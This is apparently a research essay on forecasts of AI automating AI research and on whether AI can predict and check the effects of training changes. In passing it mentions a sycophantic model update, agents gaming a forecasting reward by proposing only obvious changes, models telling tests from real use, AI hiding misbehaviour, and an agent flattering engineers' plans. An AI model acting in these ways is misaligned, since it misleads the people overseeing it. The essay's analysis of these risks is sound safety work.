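*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Separately, Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The two disagree mainly about whether AI can keep making AI research more efficient with a fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this to continue through many rounds of improvement.

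OpenAI has published targets, which reflect its plans as much as its expectations. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it met the first target on time. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

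### What evidence would change forecasters' minds

In a pilot study, METR (2025) asked forecasters how they would react to particular evidence. The participants were 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. They estimated the chance that, during some two-year period before 2029, AI would progress as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. For example, if developers double the computing power used to train a model and also use algorithms that need half as much, effective compute increases fourfold.

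The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants were asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. Both groups thought that AI beating humans at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would reveal little, since many of them already expected it by 2027. METR warns that these figures are fragile because the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

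The superforecasters may deserve less weight here than their reputation suggests. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on the same subject. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026, reports no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau as AI does more of the research. According to the report, new data may not settle the question, because people with different views make different assumptions about how AI research works.

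The reactions to METR's assessment of Anthropic fit that warning. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic has sped up but draws a different conclusion than the AI Futures Project does. Tadepalli objects that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon surpass experts in other fields, where data may be hard to collect, and that METR ruled out computing power for training as the cause of the speedup but not computing power for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more computing power for experiments when they become more productive.

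Tadepalli also doubts that the speed-up is as large as staff report, arguing that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. That figure excludes the speed-up from GPT-5.2 itself, so it is probably too low for AI as a whole.

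### No date for predicting the effects of training

None of these forecasters gives a date for when AI systems will be able to predict how a training change will affect a model, perhaps partly because researchers have barely begun to measure this ability. Chen and colleagues' benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, appeared only in September 2026, so there is no trend to extend. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, which would at least provide a related trend.

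The milestones don't require the ability to foresee side effects either. A company could prefer AI researchers to human ones even if both were equally bad at this, as long as the AI researchers ran more experiments and got better results.

The closest thing to a forecast for performance is the AI Futures Project's treatment of research taste, which includes choosing which experiments to run. In the August update, Brendan Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on tasks with checkable answers. If these results hold up, AI may already be about as good as people at guessing which idea will work. This is a modest standard, because the experts in Wen and colleagues' study of idea pairs did no better than chance.

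The closest forecast about behaviour is a remark about alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) does not think people are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up the safety research. Since Lifland also expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, this amounts to a forecast that the ability to make powerful new systems will arrive well before justified confidence in them. But reaching that confidence about a superintelligent system is much harder than predicting how training on a thousand friendly replies will change a chatbot, so the remark doesn't imply a date for the easier task.

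### Why prediction could catch up

Every training run that a company logs is a labelled example for a forecaster, with the data and settings as the input and the measured outcome as the label. Fine-tuning on 6,000 similar examples turned GPT-4.1 from a poor judge of research ideas into a fairly good one.

However, a log contains only what someone measured. OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, so a forecaster could not have used their results to learn which changes make a model flatter people. A company that keeps its old models can fill such gaps by testing them again. Running a new 200-question test on 2,000 saved models takes 400,000 answers, which requires far less computing power than 2,000 training runs. The records would still omit failures that nobody had thought to test for.

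Outcomes can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The Brier score suits this purpose because a forecaster can't improve its expected score by misstating its beliefs. If the true probability of a failure is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is

*(q − p)² + p(1 − p)*

The second part is the same whatever the forecast, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

An agent that both chooses changes and forecasts their effects could also score well by proposing only changes whose effects are obvious. A company could avoid this by training a separate forecaster on changes that other systems or people chose. Noise is harder to deal with. When Zhao and colleagues trained small models to forecast reward curves, the models learned nothing useful, and more data made them worse.

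Automated research should produce many more runs to learn from, and OpenAI's researchers already run more experiments than before. But a forecaster learns much less from a thousand small variations on one recipe than from a thousand different recipes, and agents tend to produce small variations because, as Lim and colleagues found, they rarely change their general strategy. A company could instruct them to try more varied changes, but it would then be paying for many experiments that it didn't expect to improve anything.

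### Why prediction could stay behind

The most valuable modifications may be designs that nobody has tried, so there is no record of how they perform. But new designs may mostly combine old parts. Patel gives the example of the transformer, introduced in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier, because many people had already recognised the value of attention, its central mechanism. A forecaster with good records of the parts might therefore predict how a new combination will perform.

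The transformer's inventors wanted to beat the best existing systems at translation, but it also turned out to be very good at writing text and generating images. A forecaster could have predicted its translation score correctly without foreseeing these other abilities.

A self-improving system also has to make predictions about models more capable than any in its records. This may be feasible, since Chen and colleagues' forecaster learned from twelve weaker models and still did well on five stronger ones. But those stronger models already existed, and the changes were small fine-tuning jobs. If a successor can do something its predecessors couldn't, such as tell a test from ordinary use, past failure rates could be badly misleading. Developers can reduce this problem by making each model only slightly more capable than the last, though that means moving more slowly.

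Another argument is that making a useful change takes only one success, while verifying it means ruling out every serious failure. If each of an agent's proposals has a 10% chance of helping, the agent has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works in twenty tries. Now suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that a change will avoid each of the 16 failures in AlignmentForecastBench. If the failures are independent, the forecaster can be only 44% sure that none of them will occur. With 100 possible failures, it would need to be about 99.95% sure of each one to be 95% sure overall.

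Failures are easier to forecast than they would be if they were independent. Chen and colleagues found that datasets that strongly encourage one failure tend to cause others too, so one piece of evidence can help rule out many failures. This doesn't help with an isolated failure, which could still be serious.

For small fine-tuning jobs, running an experiment may also take less effort than predicting its result, which leaves developers little reason to invest in forecasting. But these experiments produce training examples for a forecaster, which partly undercuts the argument. The difficulty is extrapolating from small runs to large ones. Scaling laws do this well for loss, but no comparable method exists for behaviour.

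### Is checking easier than producing?

People sometimes expect verification to keep up because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. For example, finding the two prime factors of 2,021 takes some work, but confirming that 43 × 47 = 2,021 is quick.

Patel thinks AI will master AI research quickly because the field is like mathematics in this respect. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method trains better models, and they can measure that without a theory of why it works. Cindy Wu objects that the hard part is defining a measure that systems can't game. Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that good measures exist, such as a model's loss on text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it can solve.

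This is a strong reply about capabilities, but Patel's measures all test what a model can do, so they would not reveal that it had become sycophantic. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, especially if an AI system tries to hide its misbehaviour.

Whether a modification is easier to check than to make depends on the modification. Someone checking a finished mathematical proof has everything they need in the proof, but someone checking a proposal for a training run does not yet have the model that the run will produce.

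- For faster training code, it usually is. A program can time the new version and compare its output with the old one's.
- For a scaffold edit with an exactly stated property, it can be easier even before the edit runs, if the agent supplies a proof.
- For training data meant to raise a benchmark score, it is easier only after training.
- For training data meant to make a chatbot friendlier, checking is harder even after training. Writing the rows takes an afternoon, but the search for side effects has no obvious end.

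Some recent results seem to show that AI agents are better at checking work than producing it. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for its agents, which succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). However, nobody matched the two kinds of task for difficulty, and a training run can be healthy while the model learns something unwanted.

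Anthropic and others have found that human code review has become a bottleneck. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study, reported by Ars Technica, in which coding agents increased the amount of code but not of finished software, because human review absorbed the gains.

### If research judgement is slow to automate

Sceptics can reasonably doubt that either ability will mature soon. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, argues that AI systems are starting to automate mathematical proof but have shown very little sign of being able to ask powerful questions. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between AI's performance on clean tasks and on messy real-world work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting. Choosing a research direction and working out how a dataset might affect a model's character are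 both messy work. If AI remains bad at both, it could remain an assistant for years, making modifications while people decide what to try and what to trust.

Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, without being able to ask powerful questions. Persistence and a wide knowledge of existing ideas may be enough for much of AI research too. If so, AI could automate making modifications without the judgement needed to foresee their effects, and would have to rely on tests to find harmful modifications.

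Halstead argues that poor "epistemics and alignment" may become the main obstacle to an automated coder, because they already limit how much agents speed up people's work. A company that couldn't rely on its agents' results would get less research out of them, so weak verification would hold back modification. But it would do so only when people noticed that something was wrong. Engineers might, for example, give more work to an agent that had learned to praise their plans.
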